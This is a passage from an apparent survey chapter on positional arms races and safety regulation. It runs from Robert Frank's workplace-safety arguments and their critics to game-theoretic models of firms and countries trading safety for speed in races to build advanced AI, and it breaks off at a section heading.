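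A reviewer at Econlib (2012) objected that parents bid for houses because governments assign children to schools by address, whereas private schools seldom do. If so, changing how children get school places would be better than regulating jobs. Frank had written in 2004 that pupils do better when their classmates come from wealthier families, which ties house prices to school quality even where local taxes do not fund the schools. Parents would therefore still care who attends a school, but address would matter much less if children could enroll anywhere. The objection applies to competition for houses near good schools but not to the Smith and Jones example.

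Frank also argues that the usual explanations for safety rules fail. One is that without them, powerful employers would deny workers protection. Suppose a guard rail for a lathe costs $30 a week to maintain and is worth $50 a week to the worker. If the employer installs it and cuts the worker's wages by $40 a week, each is $10 a week better off, so even a greedy employer has a reason to install it. Frank calls this the "no-cash-on-the-table test" in *The Darwin Economy* (quoted in Junk, 2011, *What's Wrong with The Darwin Economy*). The other explanation is that workers do not know the risks. Frank replies that coal miners had for generations watched relatives and neighbors die of black lung disease.

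The guard rail argument works only if the employer knows what the rail is worth to the worker and can cut wages to pay for it. It also doesn't prove that rank explains safety rules, since some workers may be ill-informed and others may have little bargaining power. Frank accepts that ignorance is sometimes a valid concern, and says that if employers' power holds down pay, raising pay is the better remedy.

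### Does higher pay already compensate for danger?

In the standard economic view, as Frank summarizes it in a column quoted by EconoSpeak (2013), well-informed workers accept extra risk only if they value what the extra pay buys more than the safety they lose. On this view, a rule that requires more safety forces them to buy something they think is worth less than it costs.

Frank accepts that risky jobs pay more, but argues that part of the appeal of the extra pay is getting ahead of others, and that this advantage disappears when others take the same jobs. An economist who saw Smith and Jones both turn down the safe job would conclude that they value safety at less than $50 a week, even though each values it at $100. In a classroom example from EconoSpeak (2007), based on *Choosing the Right Pond*, workers refuse to give up $10,000 for a safer job when each decides alone, though each would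 give up as much as $15,000 if all did so together.

This matters for regulation because governments use wage differences to put a value on preventing deaths, and Frank and Sunstein thought the resulting figures were too low. As evidence that people give up pay for higher rank, they cited how much more workers earn when they bring in an extra dollar for their employer. Real estate agents, who seldom work side by side, earned 70 cents more. Car salespeople, who share a showroom, earned 24 cents more, and research chemists, who work together closely, earned less than 9 cents more. Frank argues that the best chemists accept less than they are worth to be at the top of their group, while the weakest get extra pay for being at the bottom.

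To separate rank from other causes, Frank and Sunstein assumed that rank explained none of the 30 cents missing from the real estate agents' pay. They rounded the chemists' figure up to 10 cents and added the 30, which gave 40 cents. From this they estimated that a chemist would be as happy with a $4,000 raise for himself alone as with a $10,000 raise for everyone. Applied to safety, the estimate raises the value of preventing a death by 75 percent, from the government's $4 million to $7 million. A more cautious estimate, from Dutch survey data, raises it only to $4.7 million.

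*Three Questions About the Economics of Relative Position*, a response to their article, notes that such a chemist would spend $6,000 of a $10,000 raise to stop his colleagues from getting the same raise. Some people might do that, but others would pay to raise their colleagues' salaries, and the response cites direct evidence that only a minority behave as Frank and Sunstein assume. It adds that the correction could even be in the opposite direction, depending on whom people compare themselves with and what they compare.

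The objection is strong against the dollar figures, which rest on pay in three occupations and a guess about real estate agents. It weakens the argument about schools less, because parents gain from outbidding others whether or not they enjoy being richer. The argument also requires safety to be less positional than income. The economist David Friedman objected that the absolute quality of health care is what matters. Frank agreed in *Robert Frank's Reply to My Reply* and said he had always regarded health and safety as among the least positional demands.

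### People with different tastes for risk

Some workers mind danger less than others. Collins summarizes the standard account in *Robert Frank's The Darwin Economy*: workers sort themselves into jobs by how they value safety and wages, and a rule interferes with the sorting. Suppose Smith values safety at only $30 a week and everything else stays the same. He would want the risky job for its extra $50 even if he had no neighbor to compete with. Without a rule, both men still take risky jobs and get $350 each. If a rule requires safe jobs, Jones gets $400 and Smith only $330.

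Frank and Sunstein reply that societies do not usually demand unanimity. For example, drivers must keep emission controls on their cars even if they do not care about clean air. This is a reasonable defense of majority rule, but it means they can no longer claim that everyone gains.

NYU Stern's *In an op-ed, Research Scholar Robert Frank argues for workplace safety regulations* (2013) reprints an excerpt in which Frank responds to the complaint that safety rules violate workers' freedom. He compares them to helmet rules and says that both do restrict freedom, but "that's precisely what people wanted". This answer works for Jones, but not for Smith. For hockey, it relies partly on Frank's claim that players vote for helmet rules in secret ballots.

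A rule also has to cover the people who compete with one another. Frank and Sunstein point out that a rule confined to dental workers would lower their incomes relative to friends in other jobs, while a rule confined to coal miners would not change miners' rank if they compare themselves mainly with other miners. For this reason, they expected workers to resist narrow rules more than broad ones, but admitted that they had no evidence of this and that people seem to think narrow rules will benefit them.

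### Private agreements and useful competition

If everyone would gain from an agreement, the parties might make one themselves. Frank takes this objection from Ronald Coase, the economist who showed that people who can bargain freely will settle an externality efficiently whichever of them the law holds liable. Two neighbors like Smith and Jones could agree to take safe jobs. Frank replies that bargaining is often impractical among many people, and that each person has a reason to cheat. If job applicants agreed to a price limit on suits, some would buy a cheap suit and secretly pay a tailor to remake it.

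Firms solve part of the problem, since employees in the same job usually work under the same safety conditions. Frank and Sunstein accept that the trap would disappear if workers compared themselves only with colleagues. They think it remains because workers also compete with neighbors, friends and relatives, who have no say in what the firm spends on safety.

Kashdan and Klein (2006), in *Assume the Positional*, argue that voluntary arrangements reduce more of the waste than Frank acknowledges, and that the burden of proof falls on those who propose coercion. Sport gives them some support, because a league or race organizer can bind every competitor without a law. The writer Michael Shermer, a former racing cyclist, recalls in Evonomics his relief when his sport adopted a "no helmet, no race" rule. He had wanted to wear a helmet but not to stand out or lose a slight edge. Yet Shermer's *Another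 Fatal Conceit* (2012) criticizes Frank for preferring government design to self-organization. His cycling story is consistent with both views, because riders needed a common rule, but the rule applied only to people who chose to race. By contrast, parents bidding for houses across a city have no organizer who can turn them away.

Rivals may also agree to end competition that benefits others. Suppose that each company that drops a precaution in the two-rival contest also gives its customers something worth 7. When both drop it, each company loses 6, so both would welcome a rule against it. But the rule would save the companies 12 in total, while their customers would lose 14. The benefit *b* in the trap condition counts only what the rivals receive, so their support for a rule is good evidence that they are in a trap but weaker evidence that the rule is good for everyone. Frank's general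 view is that harm to others is necessary but not sufficient to justify intervention, because the restriction also does harm and the two harms have to be weighed against each other.

When companies sell the edge to their customers, prices also affect whether reducing the danger helps. Nagler (2010), in *Negative Externalities, Competition, and Consumer Choice*, studies what he calls combatant goods, such as sport utility vehicles, which protect their occupants while endangering people in smaller cars. In his model, if the alternative is free, reducing the danger makes people better off, which is the usual result. If two firms compete on price, greater danger widens the gap between their prices. When few people want the dangerous product to begin with, the wider gap can drive away enough buyers that people end up better off. In that case, a policy that made each vehicle a little less dangerous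 could do harm by putting more of them on the road.

Frank generally prefers taxes to bans. A pollution tax leads firms that can cut pollution cheaply to do so and lets the others pay, and he wants to tax high spending for the same reason. In the contest, a rival who alone drops the precaution takes 10 points of expected prize from the other, so a charge of 10 exactly cancels the edge. The rival will then drop the precaution only if *b* is greater than *c*, meaning the speed would be worth its risk to him without the competition.

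A charge can also work when the two workers value safety differently. If risky jobs carry a charge of $100 a week, Smith, who values safety at $30, still takes one, and Jones takes the safe job. If Jones receives the money from the charge, he gets $400, as much as under the safety rule, and Smith gets $350 instead of $330. The regulator needs to know how much each man values rank, but not how much he values safety. Frank and Sunstein could not agree with their critics on the value of rank.

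## Models in which rivals choose once between speed and safety

A hockey player who takes off his helmet risks only his own head, but a company that skips a safety test on a dangerous technology may cause an accident that ruins its competitors too. Most models of races to build advanced AI assume a shared hazard of this kind, meaning harm that falls on all parties, whoever dropped the precaution. In the simplest models, each rival chooses once how much safety to give up for speed, without seeing the others' choices.

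### A disaster that destroys the prize

In the earlier contest, two rivals compete for a prize of 100, and dropping the precaution alone raises a rival's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. In this version, each rival that drops it has an independent chance *q* of causing a disaster that destroys the prize for both. This risk replaces the earlier private harm of 6. The numbers are illustrative.

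If both keep the precaution, each expects 50. If only A drops it, A expects 60(1 − *q*) and B expects 40(1 − *q*), since the prize survives with probability 1 − *q*. If both drop it, the prize survives only if neither causes a disaster, so each expects 50(1 − *q*)².

If its rival keeps the precaution, a competitor does better by dropping it when 60(1 − *q*) is more than 50, which means *q* is below 1/6. If the rival drops it, the competitor does better by dropping it too when 50(1 − *q*)² is more than 40(1 − *q*), which means *q* is below 1/5.

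| *q* | Both keep | Lone dropper | Lone keeper | Both drop | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 50 | 54 | 36 | 40.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.18 | 50 | 49.2 | 32.8 | 33.6 | Assurance game |
| 0.25 | 50 | 45 | 30 | 28.1 | No race |

The contest is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *q* is below 1/6 and an assurance game when *q* is between 1/6 and 1/5. When *q* is above 1/5, both rivals keep the precaution without a rule.

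Here, competition for the prize can by itself produce an assurance game between two equal rivals, because a disaster takes a fraction of whatever a rival expects to win. It could not do so with a private harm. Dropping the precaution raises A's expected prize by a fifth, from 50 to 60, if B keeps it, but by a quarter, from 40 to 50, if B drops it. A rival that has fallen behind has less to lose and will accept a larger risk to catch up. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern when firms can watch each other and decide when to stop. If the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

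The rivals will accept a lot of danger before they hold back. With *q* just under 1/6, both drop the precaution and together run a 31 percent chance of losing everything, although neither is more likely to win than before. They are more careful if they would lose more than the prize in a disaster. If each would lose another 100, the first rival to drop the precaution would gain only if *q* were below 1/16.

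Adding rivals for the same prize made them more careful when the harm was private, but it makes them less careful when the hazard is shared, because a rival with a small share of the prize has little to lose. With five rivals, the first to drop the precaution raises its expected prize from 20 to about 27 if the prize survives, so it gains as long as *q* is below about 27 percent. At *q* = 0.25, two rivals would both keep the precaution, but five would all drop it and destroy the prize about three times in four.

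### Choosing how much safety to give up

Real developers can give up a little safety or a lot. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and much of the later work on AI races extends or criticizes its model. *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's precautions matter, because no other team finishes its AI.

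A weaker team can therefore win by taking more risk. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and keeps complete safety, for a score of −0.1. Another has a capability of 0.5 but cuts its safety to 0.5, for a score of 0. The second team wins, and its AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. A team can add at most 1 to its score by cutting safety, so differences in capability usually decide the race when *μ* is large.

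A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out teams with *e* above 1, which would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The calculation is easiest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

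- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s*, and watching another team win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the team gains the difference, *se*, that much more often. The total gain is *εse*/*μ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now riskier by *ε*. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety.

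For two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, safety is one half. As in Schelling's helmet problem, both teams give up some safety and neither gains an advantage. Each still wins half the time, but half of the winning AIs now cause a disaster, so each team's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

If enmity is only 0.5, the same two teams choose complete safety. The authors therefore recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They also suggested steering research towards approaches in which taking risks gains little. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies and takes its name from a proposal that they share extreme profits from AI. It gives two reasons why a company's enmity might be low: arriving first may not bring a large advantage, or a disaster may threaten the wider economy on which the company depends.

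### Knowing where the rivals stand

Armstrong and colleagues found the model's most surprising result when they compared teams that know no one's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The teams that need to cut safety are therefore mostly weak ones. The most capable team still wins, so the danger is high only when even that team is weak.

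If everyone's capability is public, the leader has to worry only about the team in second place, which trails it in capability by *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*. Winning is then worth about *s* − *Δ* to the second team, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It stops trying to catch up when the two are equal, at *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can keep its safety high only if it is well ahead.

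The table shows the chance of disaster that the model's formulas give in five cases.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Range of capability *μ* | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The teams are safest when they have no information. The authors thought this case was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, since groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on the model's other parameters. As *μ* grows, it becomes very unlikely that every team is weak, but not as unlikely that the top two are close together, so public knowledge is more dangerous. With low enmity and a small *μ*, as in the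 last row, public knowledge is safer.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) traces this result to the rule that the highest score always wins. Under that rule, a team that is slightly ahead is certain to win, so two teams that learn they are close have a strong incentive to cut safety. In reality, luck also matters. When Emery and colleagues let the team that is slightly behind win some of the time, teams gain less by cutting safety, and public knowledge is often safer than private knowledge. This is because teams that learn they are far apart compete less, which outweighs the extra danger from those that learn they are close. The warning about information therefore applies to races in which even a tiny lead guarantees victory.

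They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their two-team version, the risk increases as more of it comes from the loser, because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which cut more corners, and because each team has less reason to take precautions when its rival's safety protects it too. The original model therefore understates the risk of a technology that losers also go on to build and use.

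More teams usually mean more danger in the original model, as the second and third rows of the table show. The exception arises when each team knows only its own capability. With *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 19 to 44 percent if *μ* is 2, but lowers it from about 2 to 0.5 percent if *μ* is 6. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

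### Racing for a prize with negative value

Armstrong and colleagues assigned each team's capability at random. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead let each firm divide limited resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of mental work. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

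If more firms split the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. One possible reason, illustrated by the five-rival contest above, is that a firm with a smaller chance of winning also has less to lose.

There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that achieves it, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

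Suppose, as an invented example, that whoever builds AGI first has a 60 percent chance of earning 100 and a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 200. Winning is then worth 60 − 80 = −20 on average. Losing to a rival is worth −80, because the firm bears the same risk without the chance of profit. Each firm would prefer that nobody build AGI, which would be worth 0, but if somebody is going to, being first is worth 60 more than losing.

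*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for conditions under which firms invest and deploy as fast as possible despite an expected loss. The paper argues against the idea, familiar from nuclear deterrence, that rivals will restrain themselves if the shared catastrophe is large enough. In the invented example, doubling the loss from the disaster to 400 lowers the value of winning to −100 and the value of losing to −160, so winning is still better by 60. A catastrophe deters rivals to the extent that each can make it less likely by holding back, and in this example holding back only changes who wins. In the contest at the start of this section, a larger disaster did make the rivals more careful, because a rival that kept the precaution removed its own part of the risk.

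*Strategic Preemption* argues that well-designed private liability can also discourage unsafe deployment, even when the worst outcome is existential. The same AI failure could cause a smaller accident, which the firm would survive and have to pay for.

The critical number of firms also matters for policies that limit resources such as computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner on average, but its effect on the danger reverses at the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each firm can then put more into both speed and safety. A cap on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments to go slower, or a cautious publicly funded competitor can also help in some conditions.

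### Two countries

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply the same reasoning to states. Two countries each choose, once and at the same time, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk and makes AGI more dangerous. They assume that exactly one country will develop AGI. That country receives *A*, and the other receives *B* from using the technology later.

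If acceleration raises a country's chance of being first from one half to *p*, it gains (*p* − ½)(*A* − *B*) before counting the danger. The gain depends on *A* − *B*, the difference in value between arriving first and second, which has the same role as enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Even a very valuable technology creates little pressure to race if the second country benefits almost as much.

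Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries are more likely to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the risks they perceive. When the risks exceed that benefit, countries may still accelerate, but an agreement to hold back becomes more stable. That sounds more like an assurance game than the prisoner's dilemma in the report's title. Abraham and colleagues also say the United States and China may be stuck where neither can gain by changing course alone, though both would gain by changing together. This description, like the hockey player's remark about the other guys, fits both games, so it does not show whether an agreement would need enforcement.

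The model also assumes that both countries see the same risks and benefits. If they don't, one optimistic country can be enough to start a race. In the shared-hazard contest, suppose A believes *q* is 0.10 and B believes it is 0.18. A drops the precaution whatever B does. B would keep it if A did, but expects A to drop it, so B drops it too. This supports the argument in the RAND paper that coordination has to start from common knowledge of the dangers.

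In the model, one country is certain to build AGI, so the model cannot describe an agreement to build none. It also treats each country as a single decision-maker that directs its companies. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), replaces the single choice with a series of interactions between the United States and China.

### How much time a common rule would add

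None of these models gives a length of time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attaches numbers to a race among three AI companies. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers.

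Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up, which reduces the danger at every later stage. It also adds risk, because the labs spend more months exposed to the AI they already have. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three have at stake. If no catastrophe occurs, they compete for a commercial prize, and a lab with a one-year lead over a rival has 2.5 times that rival's odds of winning it.

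Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period, before the labs accepted it. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for all labs to maximize their joint payoff, the answer is 0.25 percentage points, the assumed monthly cost of waiting. A racing lab asks for much more, for two reasons:

- It counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, because the rest falls on its two rivals. This triples the required reduction to 0.75 points.
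- It also loses some of its chance at the prize. This adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 points, where 0.075 measures how strongly a month's lead affects the odds, 2 is the number of rivals, and 0.5 is the prize's share of what the labs have at stake.

A racing lab slows down only if a month of delay cuts the hazard by about 8.3 percentage points, 33 times the reduction the common rule requires.

| Conditions | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
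|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule almost halts capability research for nearly six years. A rule that could delay the end of the period by at most a year would achieve much less.

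The risk of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. If speed no longer affected the prize, the risk would fall by 63 points, or 91 percent of the gap. But this share depends on removing the contest first. If each lab first had to count all the hazard from its own research, the risk would fall from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that would close only 39 percent of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because the contest and the labs' neglect of harm multiply each other's effects. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the harm from its speed gives every gain from speed, including better odds of winning, three times as much weight relative to that harm.

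All these figures describe an assumed scenario. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research. The model calculates how much longer the period would be under a common rule if the race took 18 months and was that dangerous.

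The split between the two forces changes a good deal with these inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 to 21 points. The contest then accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first, 20 percent if removed second, and 44 percent on average. If the chance is below about 12 percent, labs don't choose the assumed 50 percent, however strong the contest is. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, but argues that the model needs a higher figure because it assumes a full-speed takeoff. If safety knowledge did not accumulate in the model, labs would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or under a common rule.

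The finding that labs race faster than they would under a common rule is more certain than the size of the difference. That finding holds whenever a month of delay reduces the hazard more at high speed than at low speed, which is true for the main scenario but not for every set of inputs. The common rule is best only for the labs, since Gan leaves out the benefits to customers of getting better AI sooner and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

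The number of labs matters here too. With two labs, research takes 11 percent of computing power and the risk is 53 percent. With four, research rises to the maximum of 95 percent and the risk to 81 percent. In these calculations, the total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab instead brings its own hazard, labs may devote less computing power to research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

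### One lab slows down

If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is only 27 percent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three, because the other two labs continue their own dangerous research. They slow down a little, from 50 to 35 percent, but most of the improvement comes from the restrained lab. If the others did not react, the risk would still fall to about 61 percent.

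In Gan's model, a small act of restraint by one lab makes its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what they keep without winning, and speed up if it is small. In a more hopeful model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can credibly commit to more caution may lead its competitors to slow down too, leaving all of them better off. How rivals respond to one lab's restraint thus depends on details of the prize that nobody has measured.

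Gan also considers the White House accord of September 2026, in which AI companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed. In the model this does not slow the race, since each lab still gains just as much from getting ahead. Audits could reduce the risk if they led labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Part of the benefit is lost because the labs respond by moving computing power from customers to capability research, whose share rises from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

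The fall to 54 percent is still slightly larger than the fall when one lab almost stops its research. Nothing in the model is a reason to dismiss audits, but the estimate assumes a fivefold increase in safety research, which the accord does not require. The estimate also doesn't account for how well the controls would work.

Another way to remove the race in Gan's model is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and because each lab's research advances all of them equally, each takes into account all the hazard its research adds. The labs slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous, but their teams learn only how far along the others are, while Gan's labs receive the findings themselves. In practice, publishing delays and secret research would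 restore some of the advantage, and foreign rivals could also use the findings.

### When safety wins customers

Competition does not always reduce safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot might give a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation. Each agency can pay for extra training to reduce such errors.

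An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs for each sale, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from its competitors. This gives each agency an additional reason to invest in safety, and competition generally leads them to spend more on it than they would if they agreed on a common level to maximize their combined profits.

This is the reverse of the usual race, mainly because safety helps a business compete instead of holding it back. Tsoy assumes that additional safety training makes the product cheaper to operate and does not slow it down or make it less useful. The result also requires that the agencies pay for their own accidents, but that alone is not enough. The two rivals in the earlier contest with a private harm of 6 also bore the harm from their own accidents, but they dropped the precaution because it slowed them down. If the agencies' accidents hurt only other people,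 extra safety training would only add to the agencies' expenses, and they would have no commercial reason to buy it.

The supplier of the language model has a weaker incentive to invest in safety because its safety training benefits every agency, but the supplier recovers only part of that benefit through fees. It may therefore invest too little. A legal minimum raises safety in the model, though a strict one lowers profits and could drive the supplier out of the market.

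Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so the result does not contradict the models of AI races. A company can face both kinds of incentive. Customers notice when a chatbot gives bad advice and may switch to a competitor, which gives the company a reason to fix it. They are much less able to notice that the company has slightly raised the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Competition could therefore make AI products more reliable in everyday use while making their development more dangerous.

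## Models in which rivals watch and answer each other

In the models so far, each rival chooses once, without a chance to react to what the others do. Real rivals usually meet again, as hockey teams do throughout a season and AI companies do when they release one model after another. If one rival drops a precaution, the others may drop theirs in response, and this prospect can be enough to make it keep the precaution.

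### What a response is worth

In the earlier two-rival contest with a private harm of 6, each rival expects 50 if both keep the precaution, 44 if both drop it, and 54 if it drops the precaution alone. Played once, this is a prisoner's dilemma. The rivals could instead repeat the contest, with a probability *δ* after each round that another follows. In the strategy game theorists call a grim trigger, each rival keeps the precaution until the other drops it, and then drops it for good.

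A rival that drops the precaution gains 4 points in that round and loses 6 in every later round, because both then get 44 instead of 50. On average there are *δ*/(1 − *δ*) later rounds, so dropping the precaution brings no net gain if 6*δ*/(1 − *δ*) is at least 4, which means *δ* is at least 0.4. The precaution can then survive without a regulator, but two rivals who each expect the other to drop it will still both drop it. Repetition has given the prisoner's dilemma a second, better equilibrium, like the one in an assurance game.

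A rival's response deters cheating only if it comes soon enough. If the rival needs *n* rounds to notice, the cheat collects 4 points in each of those rounds before the losses begin, and the condition becomes *δⁿ* ≥ 0.4. With a delay of two rounds, *δ* must be at least 0.63, and with five rounds, 0.83. A response also can't deter cheating if the first round decides the outcome.

### A race of many rounds

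Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race in which the distance to the finish matters. Two teams need *W* rounds to reach "AI supremacy" in some field, and the first to get there wins a prize *B*. Each round, they also share revenue *b* from their products in proportion to their speed. A safe team pays a cost *c* each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed *s*, so it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds.

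In each round, an unsafe team has a chance *f* of being found out and losing that round's revenue. It also has a chance *p* of causing a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. A team that works unsafely half the time faces half the risk of disaster. In the main version, the disaster hurts only the team that caused it.

Teams follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe team starts safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 teams and calculate how common each strategy becomes in the long run. The teams tend to copy more successful ones and occasionally try something else, rather than working out the best strategy.

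#### When the prize is near

If the race is short and the prize large, revenue along the way hardly matters. The average payoffs per round, in units of *B*/*W*, are then:

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | *s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*)/2 |

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. Safe strategies spread through the population when *p* is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3*s*). Above this threshold, a team equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival does better by being safe.

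Suppose teams that skip safety precautions are 50 percent faster, so *s* = 1.5. When the risk of disaster is below 33 percent, teams skip precautions and earn more that way. When it is above 78 percent, they take precautions without any rule. Between 33 and 78 percent, they skip precautions although all would earn more if all took them, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation only for this range.

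The table also shows which game the teams are playing. A team facing a safe rival gains by going unsafe if *p* is below 67 percent. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma from 33 to 67 percent, and a rule would need lasting enforcement. Above 67 percent it is an assurance game, but up to 78 percent imitation still leads most teams to the worse equilibrium. Between 67 and 78 percent, a rule might only have to get everyone to switch together.

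Conditional safety doesn't help in a short race. The conditional team falls behind in the first round, then works as fast as its unsafe rival but never catches up. Monitoring doesn't help either, because a team that gets caught loses one round's revenue but can still win the prize.

#### When the prize is distant

If the finish is very far away, only the revenue in each round matters, not the prize. In Han and colleagues' main example, *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5. Two safe teams each earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 per round. If nobody monitors them, two unsafe teams each earn 2 per round before counting disasters, or 2(1 − *p*) on average. Both teams are therefore better off being safe only if *p* is above 50 percent.

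An always-safe strategy beats an always-unsafe one only if *p* is above 64 percent, because the unsafe team takes a larger share of the revenue in every round. A conditionally safe strategy beats the always-unsafe one once *p* is above 25 percent, because it loses only one round before matching its unsafe rival, so the threat of a response does protect the precaution in this model.

According to these figures, when the disaster risk is between 25 and 50 percent, conditional teams keep the population safe even though all would earn more by being unsafe. Han and colleagues suggest that policy should encourage risk-taking in that range. This result depends on a questionable step in their payoff formulas, which apply the disaster risk to the always-unsafe team but not to a conditional team that works unsafely in response. If a conditional team took the same risk in those rounds, its threshold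 would rise from 25 to 50 percent, the point where safety becomes better for both teams.

Monitoring can still cause too much caution. If others discover unsafe work half the time, the always-safe strategy beats the always-unsafe one even when disasters never happen. Yet two unsafe teams would earn more than two safe ones at any disaster risk below 33 percent.

#### When is unsafe speed better?

Han and colleagues measure social welfare by what the teams earn. This measure leaves out any gain to customers from faster progress and any harm to bystanders from a disaster.

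The case for unsafe speed in a short race also depends on averaging payoffs per round. Two teams that finish in two-thirds of the time earn the same prize at 1.5 times the rate, which helps them if they can use the saved time to earn at that rate again. If there is only one prize and its date does not matter, two unsafe teams expect (1 − *p*)*B*/2 each, while two safe teams expect *B*/2 each, so both teams do better when both are safe, at any risk of disaster. The factor *s* plays the same role as the benefit *b* in the earlier trap condition, because both measure the benefit of speed that remains when everyone is fast.

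More rivals make the trap larger. In a short race with *N* teams, safe strategies spread only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(*N·H·s*), where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. When *s* = 1.5, this threshold is 78 percent for two teams and 94 percent for five, but safety becomes better for all at 33 percent in both cases. With more teams, at least one is more likely to be unsafe, and one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from the safe teams.

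If a disaster also destroys the earnings of safe rivals, the thresholds in a short race don't change, because a safe team facing an unsafe one would earn almost nothing anyway. In a long race, shared harm makes unsafe behavior more common because it reduces what a safe or conditional team earns against an unsafe one but leaves the unsafe team's payoff the same.

### Racing ahead of a safety threshold

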